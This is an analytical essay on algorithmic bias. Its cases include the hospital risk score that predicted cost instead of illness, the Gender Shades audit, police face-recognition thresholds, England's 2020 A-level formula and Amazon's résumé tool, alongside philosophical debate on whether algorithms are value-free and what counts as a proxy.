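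Hospitals and insurers use the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The care programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe in advance who will benefit, so hospitals assume it will be the patients with the greatest needs and buy software to predict need.

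### Sicker patients with the same score

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers calculate that the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates.

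The overall averages would not have revealed this. Black patients had slightly higher scores than white patients and 12% more spending in the hospital's records, but they had 58% more chronic conditions.

To estimate how many places Black patients were losing, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is the percentage of identified patients who would be Black, not the percentage of Black patients who should have been identified, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. It probably overstates the share that a simple ranking by illness would produce, because the swaps brought in only Black patients and left out sick white patients below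 the threshold.

### Accurate about cost

The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

| At the same score | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
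| Next year's cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Next year's cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

An auditor testing the score for calibration would have passed it on the first two rows and failed it on the third. The argument that fairness requires calibration is convincing only if the test uses the outcome that matters.

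The score could pass one test and fail the other because less money goes to Black patients who are equally sick. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Let C be a patient's cost and H the number of conditions, and suppose that C = kH, where k is the average spending per condition. If two patients have the same predicted cost and the predictions are right, then

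H(Black) / H(white) = k(white) / k(Black).

Suppose a hospital spends $2,500 per condition on white patients and $2,000 on Black patients. A predicted cost of $10,000 then means four conditions for a white patient and five for a Black patient. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health," since even a perfect forecast of cost would reproduce this gap.

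Several things may explain the lower spending on Black patients. Even with insurance, poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children to see a doctor. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have good historical reasons to distrust doctors. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which fits these explanations.

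*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this "label bias", the use of a biased stand-in for the outcome one would ideally predict. Arrests can be a biased measure of crime in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who wants reliable workers and measures reliability by former employers' recommendations. If the former employers judged women more harshly than men for missing the same number of days, a system that predicted the recommendations perfectly would underrate women.

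A model's input features can introduce a similar error. The checklist describes a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening and sinusitis. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who see doctors often.

### Changing the target

The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7% under the third. The third model was less effective at identifying the most expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% under the first.

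The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on its own national data. Becker's reports that among nearly 3.7 million insured patients, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients, and NIHCM, a health care research foundation, explains that this compares patients with the same score. The manufacturer and the researchers built a version whose target combined predicted cost with predicted chronic conditions. Healthcare Dive reports that this reduced bias by 84%, which would leave about 7,800 excess conditions, while Chicago Booth, the business school where Mullainathan worked, reports 86%.

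This case supports the technical view of bias better than any other. Changing one faulty variable removed most of the measured disparity. The fix did not require adding race to the formula or setting separate thresholds, and the theorems about conflicting fairness criteria did not prevent it. The manufacturer had no reason to defend the old version once it had seen the figures.

Changing the target would also have raised the share of Black patients enrolled by more than doctors' judgment did. Doctors could see patients' records and decide whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

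However, the 84% figure refers to scores, and nobody has shown how much the new version improved patients' health. The new version also did not address the cause of the disparity, so a hospital that enrols the right patients may still spend $1,801 less on a Black patient than on an equally sick white one.

### Choosing what to predict

Calling cost the wrong target assumes that the programme exists to treat illness. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that part of its purpose is to save money, so they consider the manufacturer's choice reasonable. Predicting cost was also normal practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

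If an insurer openly wanted only to reduce its spending, it would do better to predict avoidable cost than total cost, because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies. But it would have no technical reason to predict illness. Anyone who objected would have to make the moral argument that a health programme should not pass over sick people because they have been cheap to treat.

The same is true of choosing a measure of health. A count of chronic conditions gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure. A better measure would give conditions different weights, and somebody would have to decide how much a year of life counts against a year without pain. The sickest patients may also not be the ones extra nursing helps most. All three of the researchers' models were defensible ways to estimate who would benefit, yet the Black share of the highest-risk group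 was nearly twice as large in one as in another.

A defender of the technical view can reply that once a hospital has stated its purpose, finding the best target for the algorithm to predict is an empirical question. That is mostly right in this case, because the score's declared purpose was to identify people with complex health needs, and it did that badly for Black patients by its makers' own standard. The moral disagreement starts when a hospital's purposes conflict or its stated purpose is objectionable.

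### Can an algorithm be free of values?

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Johnson argues that values affect a system's predictions as well as the choice of what to predict. She sets that choice aside because everyone agrees that it depends on values. Many people would still think the prediction itself is neutral, so she asks whether even a superhuman engineer, with no prejudices and no employer to please, could get from data to predictions without relying on social or ethical values.

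Johnson's argument begins with the fact that many rules fit any finite set of data on past patients but disagree about the next patient. An engineer therefore needs further assumptions, such as a preference for simple rules. Defenders of value-free science accept this but hold that such preferences should serve only truth. Johnson, following the philosopher Helen Longino, replies that we can't cleanly separate such preferences from social ones. In 1992 American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien with one recommended dose for both sexes. Two decades later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. Johnson thinks the preference for simplicity had incorporated a social assumption that men are the standard case. But one could also criticise the single dose as inaccurate for women, without mentioning social values.

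Her other argument, from inductive risk, is stronger. Evidence never makes a conclusion certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point in 1953. A manufacturer needs stronger evidence that a seat belt buckle is sound than that a trouser belt buckle is. Johnson's parallel example is software that recognises human shapes, where 70% accuracy might be enough for switching on office lights but not for stopping a car before it hits a pedestrian. The hospital has to make the same decision when it sets a threshold for enrolment, as do lenders and courts when they set theirs.

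The standard reply comes from Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. The hospital score appears to fit, since the manufacturer supplies a number and the hospital chooses the threshold. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting that it is correct, and that accepting a wrong one can also do harm. Johnson doesn't settle the dispute, but points out that most deployed systems go on to classify people, so Jeffrey's defence would cover few of them.

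Even a simple numerical prediction can depend on a judgment about how much different errors matter. Suppose that of ten patients with identical records, nine will cost $1,000 next year and one will cost $91,000. A program trained to minimise squared errors will predict $10,000 for each patient, the mean. A program trained to minimise absolute errors will predict $1,000, the median. The two programs have the same target and data but different loss functions, the formulas that set how much each error counts. The records don't show which loss function the engineer should use.

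Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), initially counts the loss function, like the target, as part of stating the problem. The next step is to get from data to a rule, and engineers often have reasons for their choices there that concern only truth. An early program for reading handwritten digits, for example, used a network designed on the principle that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere. Because this is a fact about images and not a political judgment, Sterkenburg thinks Johnson moves too quickly from missing evidence to social values. But the same engineers chose a loss function partly because the training method could not work with a simple count of mistakes. Sterkenburg concludes that such practical judgments are unavoidable, and doubts that stating the problem can be fully separated from solving it.

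The claim that algorithms are neutral is therefore true only in a limited sense. Once somebody has fixed the target and the loss function, people with opposed values can check the predictions and agree on the result, as they could with the cost figures in the table. This gives patients little reassurance, because the hospital score's target caused the harm. Johnson concludes that algorithms need outside ethical oversight, perhaps from review boards like those that approve research on human subjects.

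### Audits and rules since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues offered other organisations free help with removing bias from their health care algorithms. Meanwhile, doctors began to reconsider formulas that, unlike the hospital score, used race openly. Some methods for interpreting breathing tests set a lower normal range for Black patients, so the same result could count as impaired in a white patient and normal in a Black one. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that lung disease often went undiagnosed in Black patients, and that in 2023 a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided that race should not be used to interpret the tests. Other medical societies have also dropped race from their formulas.

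The hospital score's new target is a count of chronic conditions, which leaves out any that no doctor has recorded. It may therefore still underestimate how sick people are if they have had trouble getting care.

Federal law now explicitly covers such tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under that section with a provision on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The term includes paper flowcharts for sorting patients as well as software, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Hospitals must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use these tools, according to The Salus Group, a benefits consultancy.

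In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the rule concerning gender identity (IFEBP, 2026). The department confirmed in a June 2026 notice that the other provisions remain in force (Federal Register, 2026), so the duty concerning decision tools still applies.

A hospital with a duty to look for discrimination still has to work out how to find it. If it searched only for tools that use race, it would miss the score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether tools in use are biased. Two hospitals could therefore test the same software, one against cost and the other against illness, and reach opposite conclusions.

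## Face analysis: is the bias only in the data?

The hospital score failed because its makers chose the wrong target. Software that analyses faces rarely has this problem, because the correct answer already exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts forecasting crime with unlocking a phone by face recognition, where the person holding the phone either is the owner or isn't. Nearly perfect accuracy is possible in such tasks, and the theorems about conflicting fairness criteria don't apply to perfect predictions. If better data can remove bias anywhere, it should do so in face analysis.

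### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned women. Even in one that the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, dark-skinned women made up 4.4%. The researchers therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker.

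| Share whose sex the product got wrong, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper calls its accuracy figures positive predictive values, but they match the overall totals only if each is the share of a group that the product classified correctly.

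A buyer who saw only the bottom row might have thought the products suitable for everyone. Even separate figures for sex and skin colour would not have shown how often the products were wrong about darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product was wrong about 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members' skin ranged from light to dark. Microsoft's product misidentified the sex of 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no other mistakes, although there were only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Photo quality therefore can't be the whole explanation. The companies had not revealed what data they trained on, so the audit could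 not determine what caused the errors.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The companies had no access to the test photographs, so they could not have trained on them. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, got the sex of 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women wrong. These results don't prove that bad publicity caused the improvement, but they show that most of the three companies' earlier errors were avoidable.

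### A blurred photograph of Barack Obama

In June 2020 a picture spread on Twitter showing how PULSE, a tool that sharpens blurred photographs, had turned a blurred but recognisable Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. LeCun's remark that systems are biased when their data are biased was a reply to this picture. He explained that the network behind the tool had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that if someone trained the same system on pictures from Senegal, "everyone will look African." Gebru, who by then co-led Google's team on AI ethics, objected, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." LeCun answered that he was explaining one system and had never said that data were the only cause.

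Even for that one system, the data may not be the whole explanation. A blurred picture is compatible with many sharp faces, and a tool has to return one of them. Suppose 100 people look identical when blurred, and 70 are white and 30 are Black. A tool that always returns the most likely face will make all 100 white, even if it learned from a perfectly accurate sample. A tool that selects at random in proportion to the sample would make about 70 white and 30 Black. The two tools have the same data and differ only in their selection rule. LeCun's imagined Senegalese version would have the opposite fault, making a white visitor look African.

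### A method that favours the majority

Stinson thinks people who argue about biased algorithms often mean different things by "algorithm". Those who deny that algorithms can be biased usually mean pure mathematics, as Saavedra did, while critics usually mean a whole system in use, including its data, its operators and the people it affects. Stinson defends an intermediate claim, that a set of rules for a particular task can itself be biased.

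On Stinson's account, bias can enter when developers choose a problem, collect data, design a method, build a model or put it to use. A 2016 study that tried to recognise criminals from the shape of their faces went wrong in the choice of problem, because convictions partly reflect whom police and courts pursue. YouTube's recommendations went wrong in the design, which maximised viewing time, a target much like the hospital score's. As an example of bias in use, Stinson notes that police forces can buy powerful face-search software that the communities they police can't.

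The clearest evidence that a method can add bias of its own comes from cases where nothing is wrong with the data. Stinson takes one from Mehrdad Ghadiri and colleagues, who studied k-means, a standard way of sorting data into groups. It places a chosen number of centres to minimize the total squared distance from each case to its nearest centre. A company might use k-means to pick two shirt sizes for 95 people, of whom 45 measure 90 cm around the chest, 45 measure 100 cm and five measure 115 cm. The resulting sizes are 90 cm and 101.5 cm. The 90 smaller people are all within 1.5 cm of a size, but the five largest are 13.5 cm from the nearest one. Ghadiri and colleagues changed the rule to minimize the average squared error of the worse-served group. If the 90 smaller people are one group and the five largest are the other, the new sizes are 95 cm and 115 cm. The five largest then get a perfect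 fit, and everyone else is 5 cm off.

All the measurements are correct and they include everyone. The first result still favours the majority, because the method adds up errors regardless of who bears them. Many systems trained for the highest average accuracy do the same.

The first result isn't obviously unfair, though. A company with only two sizes could reasonably prefer to fit 90 people almost perfectly. Stinson thinks a statistical bias becomes a moral one when it results in unfair discrimination, as Friedman and Nissenbaum defined it. A badly fitting shirt hardly counts, but an oximeter that misses dangerously low oxygen does. Stinson argues that the makers of oximeters should have aimed to avoid missed cases as well as to be accurate on average.

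### Changing the data instead of the method

The best reply on LeCun's side is that a method like k-means favours the majority only because the data contain one. If the shirt company enters each of its five largest customers 18 times, ordinary k-means picks 95 cm and 115 cm, the same sizes as the altered method. This works for any method that minimises a sum of errors, because entering a case 18 times has the same effect as multiplying its error by 18. An engineer who can get the same result by changing the data or the rule may reasonably choose to change the data. LeCun has also argued that biased data are easier to fix than biased people, and how quickly the three companies improved their products supports him.

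But this reply changes what "biased data" means. The original 95 measurements were accurate, and the longer list describes a population that doesn't exist. Somebody distorted the data on purpose to offset what the method does.

The same difficulty arises with any representative sample. At the 2021 census, 81.7% of people in England and Wales were white and 4.0% were Black, so a representative sample of 10,000 faces would contain about 8,170 white people and 400 Black people. The uncertainty of an average is measured by its standard error, σ/√n, where σ is the spread of the values and n is the number of cases. If both groups had the same spread, the average for Black people would be about 4.5 times as uncertain as the average for white people (√(8,170/400)). A neural network learns something far more complicated than an average, but it also generally does worse on kinds of faces that are rare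 in its training data. To contain equal numbers from each group, the sample would have to include Black people at about 20 times the rate of white people, and it would no longer be representative. An engineer who promises unbiased data therefore has to decide whether the sample should match the population or serve every group equally well.

More data doesn't close every gap in accuracy. In 2018 Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM digitally altered the skin colour in photographs and found that this made little difference to software that guesses a person's sex. Their evidence suggested that the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks mattered more. The software also treated lip and eye make-up as a strong sign that a face was female. Developers often train and test such software on photographs of celebrities, many of whom wear make-up. Adding more photographs of actresses of every skin colour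 would leave that association in place, and the software could still mistake women without make-up for men.

LeCun's defenders could call this a data problem too, since adding photographs of women without make-up to the training data might solve it. But someone would first have to notice that those photographs were missing, and counting faces by race and sex wouldn't reveal that. Balancing the number of men and women may not even close the accuracy gap between them. In 2020, Vítor Albiero and colleagues trained face recognition networks on seven mixes of men and women. Equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the training data contained more men than women.

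### England's A-level grades

The formula that replaced England's cancelled A-level exams in 2020 is a harder case for LeCun, because its main data were complete records of past results. Ofqual, the exam regulator, first asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. For each subject at each school, it then took the grades from the previous three years and adjusted them if the new pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams. Finally, it assigned the resulting grades to pupils in rank order. If 10% of a school's past pupils had earned an A, roughly the top three in a class of 30 got one, whatever their teacher had predicted.

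Small classes needed a different rule, because the results of a handful of past pupils are a poor guide to the next handful. For five pupils or fewer, Ofqual used the teachers' grades. Between five and 15, it mixed the teachers' grades with the formula's, and above 15 it used only the formula. It measured class size by a kind of average of current and past pupil numbers.

Teachers' predictions were generally generous, so pupils in small classes gained. Suppose 20% of past pupils at each of two schools earned an A, and teachers predict an A for 40% of the current ones. In a class of 30, teachers predict 12 As and the formula awards six. In a class of five, teachers predict two As and both pupils keep them. Private schools had more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at state comprehensives. After days of protest,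 the government let pupils have the grades their teachers had predicted if those were higher.

The formula contained no information about pupils' social class, and each of its steps had a respectable statistical reason. Stinson nevertheless considers it oppressive, as the philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner define the term. The formula disadvantaged the same people as the existing class system did, and it helped to keep them disadvantaged by denying them university places. The definition also requires that the class system helped to produce the formula. Stinson thinks it probably did, because the designers failed to allow for talented pupils at schools with poor results.

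Someone on LeCun's side could answer that the teachers' grades were also data, and that they were biased upwards. If teachers had predicted accurately, the rule for small classes would have given nobody an advantage. That is correct, but the formula had another fault. In large classes the school's record limited the grade the best pupil could get, however accurate that record was, and only a different formula could have fixed this.

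### Finding one face among thousands

Gender Shades tested whether software could correctly classify people by sex. Police mostly use face software to identify people, and a program that misclassifies a woman as a man may still match two photographs of her correctly. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, found that most face recognition algorithms also performed differently across demographic groups. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose table dates from March 2025, false matches occur mainly because two people's faces are similar, even when the photographs are flawless. Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that the differences remained in NIST's latest tests, which compare one photograph with another.

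Defenders reply that the differences are tiny. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives the example of an algorithm that wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of Black women, ten times the rate for white men. This is a good defence of phone locks, which make one comparison at a time. But in a search of 1,000 similar people, an error rate of 0.01% gives about a 10% chance of at least one false match, and a rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance, so police systems need much stricter thresholds.

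The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that British police use to search the Police National Database, which holds photographs taken after arrest. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 such photographs. When a volunteer's picture was in the collection, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then removed the volunteers' pictures and counted how often the software matched a volunteer to somebody else.

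| Threshold | Right person found | False match: Black women | Black men | Asian people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

Every row uses the same software and training data. At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches. At 0.70, a search for a Black woman was about six times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white person. The bias therefore depends partly on the person who sets the threshold, not only on the training data.

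A high threshold also makes the software miss more people. At 0.90 it missed 8% of the people it should have found, and it found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. But misses and false matches harm different people. A miss may let a suspect go free, while a false match can make a suspect of someone who happens to be in the database, usually someone of the same race and sex as the person in the photograph.

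According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025, and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). More representative training data might have narrowed the gap, but the police could have removed most of the false matches straight away by raising the threshold.

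The government answers that trained staff check every suggested match and that better software is coming. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the replacement, made by Idemia, has settings with high accuracy and "no significant demographic variation". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm for such searches, which forces can adopt from 2027, as "without bias". That is a stronger claim, because a difference can exist without being statistically significant. In the test of the old software, the difference between 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people at a threshold of 0.85 was also not statistically significant, in a study with only 60 Black women.

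Still, the best systems now make very few mistakes. The Metropolitan Police's live cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the cameras' 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Their false positive rate was 0.0003%. When errors are that rare, few people are affected even if one group's error rate is many times another's.

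### When accuracy is equal

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurry image of a shoplifter to his old driving licence photograph. POST links the British police's search software to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Such arrests would be just as wrong for the person arrested if the software's error rates were equal across groups. The arrests also depend on an officer treating a possible match as good enough. In 2024 Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face search alone.

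Software that is equally accurate for every group can also harm one group more if police use it on that group more often. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation which found that Black Americans were more likely than others to be the subject of police face searches. The National Physical Laboratory calculated how large this effect could be in England and Wales. If the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the population, Black men would make up 5% of the people the software wrongly ranked first. If they had the same mix as people arrested, the figure would be 10%. The software is the same in both calculations, and the laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than algorithmic bias.

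Other critics object to the scanning itself. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces in a trial at London railway stations. There was one false match, and no arrest came directly from the cameras. A single false match is excellent by the standards of an accuracy test, but people who think the police should not check half a million travellers against a list of suspects would still object, and better software would make such checks easier to extend.

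Supporters answer that the cameras catch dangerous people and that the police delete the images of anyone who doesn't match. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in about six months, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime there fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, although this doesn't show that the cameras caused the fall. POST cites a public survey in which 64% of respondents supported police use of the technology and 11% opposed it.

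These are arguments about whether the benefits justify the intrusion, and comparing error rates between groups can't settle them. In November 2026 the Home Office promised a law that would limit face recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present, and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force that broke the rules. Those limits address the objection, which retraining the software can't do. For people the police already watch more closely than others, software that recognises their faces more reliably may even make matters worse.

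## Hiring software: how sex and race return after they are removed

Face software works from pictures, which show a person's skin and usually their sex, but hiring software mostly works from text, so its makers can remove both before training it. Amazon's attempt to automate recruitment is the best-known evidence that removing them is not enough to prevent bias.

### Amazon's résumé tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources, describes Amazon programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and places, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. Amazon had received those résumés over ten years, mostly from men.

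By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs favoured men. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming languages, and more weight to verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

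Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but the models might still have sorted applicants by sex in some other way. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. Treating the sexes equally would not have fixed this second problem. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

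### How a model rebuilds sex from a résumé

Suppose a company has files on 1,000 equally able past applicants, 800 men and 200 women. Its recruiters hired 30% of the men and 15% of the women. The files don't record anyone's sex, but 40 of the women mention a women's club or team, and half the men and a fifth of the women use the verb "executed".

| Résumé | Applicants | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
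| Contains "women's" | 40 | 6 | 15.0% |
| Does not contain "women's" | 960 | 264 | 27.5% |
| Contains "executed" | 440 | 126 | 28.6% |
| Does not contain "executed" | 560 | 144 | 25.7% |

A program searching for the rule that best reproduces these hiring decisions will mark down "women's" and mark up "executed". Neither word is related to ability here, but each predicts who got hired because it correlates with sex and the recruiters preferred men.

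The penalty depends on that preference. If the recruiters had hired 30% of both sexes, neither word would have mattered, however few women had applied. So if Amazon's models predicted hiring decisions, a shortage of women in the files isn't enough to explain what happened there. Dastin doesn't report what the models predicted. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, describes a different design, in which software looks for résumés that resemble those it learned from. Reproducing the make-up of the existing workforce is then "virtually guaranteed". A shortage of women could do harm by itself in such a system, because the résumés it learned from would hardly ever mention a women's chess club.

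Deleting the word "women's" removes one clue to an applicant's sex and leaves the rest. If half the applicants are women, and a feature is found in 60% of women and 40% of men, guessing an applicant's sex from that feature is right 60% of the time. Going by the majority of ten such features is right 73% of the time, and going by the majority of a hundred is right 98% of the time. If the company deletes ten of the hundred, the other 90 still give 97%. These figures assume that the features are independent within each sex. Real features overlap, so the same accuracy would take more of them, but Amazon's models had 50,000 terms to draw on. The program gives each feature a small weight, and the weights add up to much the same thing as a guess at the applicant's sex, without a separate step to make one.

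Deleting everything that correlates with sex would also remove much of what an employer needs to know, such as experience and degree subject. A better repair uses the applicants' sex, which the company wanted to avoid. If the files record it, a program can compare women with women. In the example, 15% of women got jobs whether or not their résumés included the word "women's" (6 of 40 with it and 24 of 160 without it). A model that includes sex will therefore give the word no weight, and the company can then score all new applicants as if they were the same sex. This works only if the recruiters were prejudiced against women in general. If they had particularly disliked women's clubs, the model would still penalize the word.

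### What makes a feature a proxy?

An employer who wants to ban proxies for sex and race, as well as sex and race themselves, needs to know which features count as proxies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several rival accounts of this. Attendance at a women's college and postcode are good test cases for these accounts, since many people would want to call both proxies.

On the simplest account, a proxy is a feature strongly correlated with the protected trait. But a correlation can be strong in only one direction. Almost everyone who went to a women's college is a woman, but most women went somewhere else. In 1979 the US Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for civil service jobs. Nearly all veterans were men, but the people without the preference included many men as well as women, and this was part of the court's reason for declining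 to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex. A correlation can also vary by place. Postcodes may reveal race quite reliably in a segregated city and hardly at all in a mixed one, so the same software could use a proxy in one city and not in another.

On a second account, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the trait. Once we know someone's sex, the feature should tell us nothing more:

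P(outcome given feature and sex) = P(outcome given sex).

In the example above, the word "women's" passes this test exactly, and so does a women's college if its computing courses are as good as anyone else's. This account explains well what is wrong with marking such graduates down, because banning the use of sex would achieve little if employers could use something whose whole predictive value comes from sex. But postcodes also reflect income and wealth, which help to predict whether someone will repay a loan, so they fail the test and would not be proxies for race however segregated the city. The problem is the word "only", since most real features carry other information too. Weakening it to "mostly" brings back the question of how much is enough.

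A third account considers why the correlation exists. Hellman suggests that a feature may be a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of past injustice against them. On this account, postcodes qualify, because housing discrimination helped to determine who lives where. Women's colleges arguably qualify too, since many of them opened when other colleges refused to admit women. The account has difficulty explaining the Toronto classrooms, where the first letter of a surname plainly stood in for race. Surnames beginning with Z are common among Chinese-Canadians because of how Chinese names are spelled in English, not because of injustice.

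US courts sometimes rely on intention instead, and treat a feature as a proxy when someone uses it deliberately to select by race or sex. Nobody has suggested that Amazon's engineers meant to exclude women, so by that standard the tool used no proxies.

I don't expect one definition to cover all these cases, because the people affected have different complaints. A graduate of a women's college loses marks for something that has no bearing on how well she programs. Someone from a segregated neighbourhood may lose marks for something that predicts the outcome only because of how others treated her family.

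### Are such features part of sex and race?

All these accounts treat the feature and the trait as separate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny this in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but within departments women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a diagram in which sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. He identifies intentional discrimination with the direct effect, which a researcher can measure by holding the department fixed.

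Such a diagram assumes modularity, meaning that you can change one link without changing anything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is false of sex, which they compare with being Catholic. The Pope's infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not an effect of it. Anyone who asks what effect Catholicism would have without the Pope, Sunday Mass and the resurrection is asking about some other religion. Similarly, they argue, part of what sex means in our society is that more men than women study maths and that people associate maths with men.

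An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational, and may be wronging the applicants, but this lacks the special seriousness of sex discrimination. It would have that seriousness if society steered people with attached earlobes away from maths and treated them as unsuited to it. Because such steering makes the trait a matter of justice, it is odd to subtract it before asking whether anyone discriminated.

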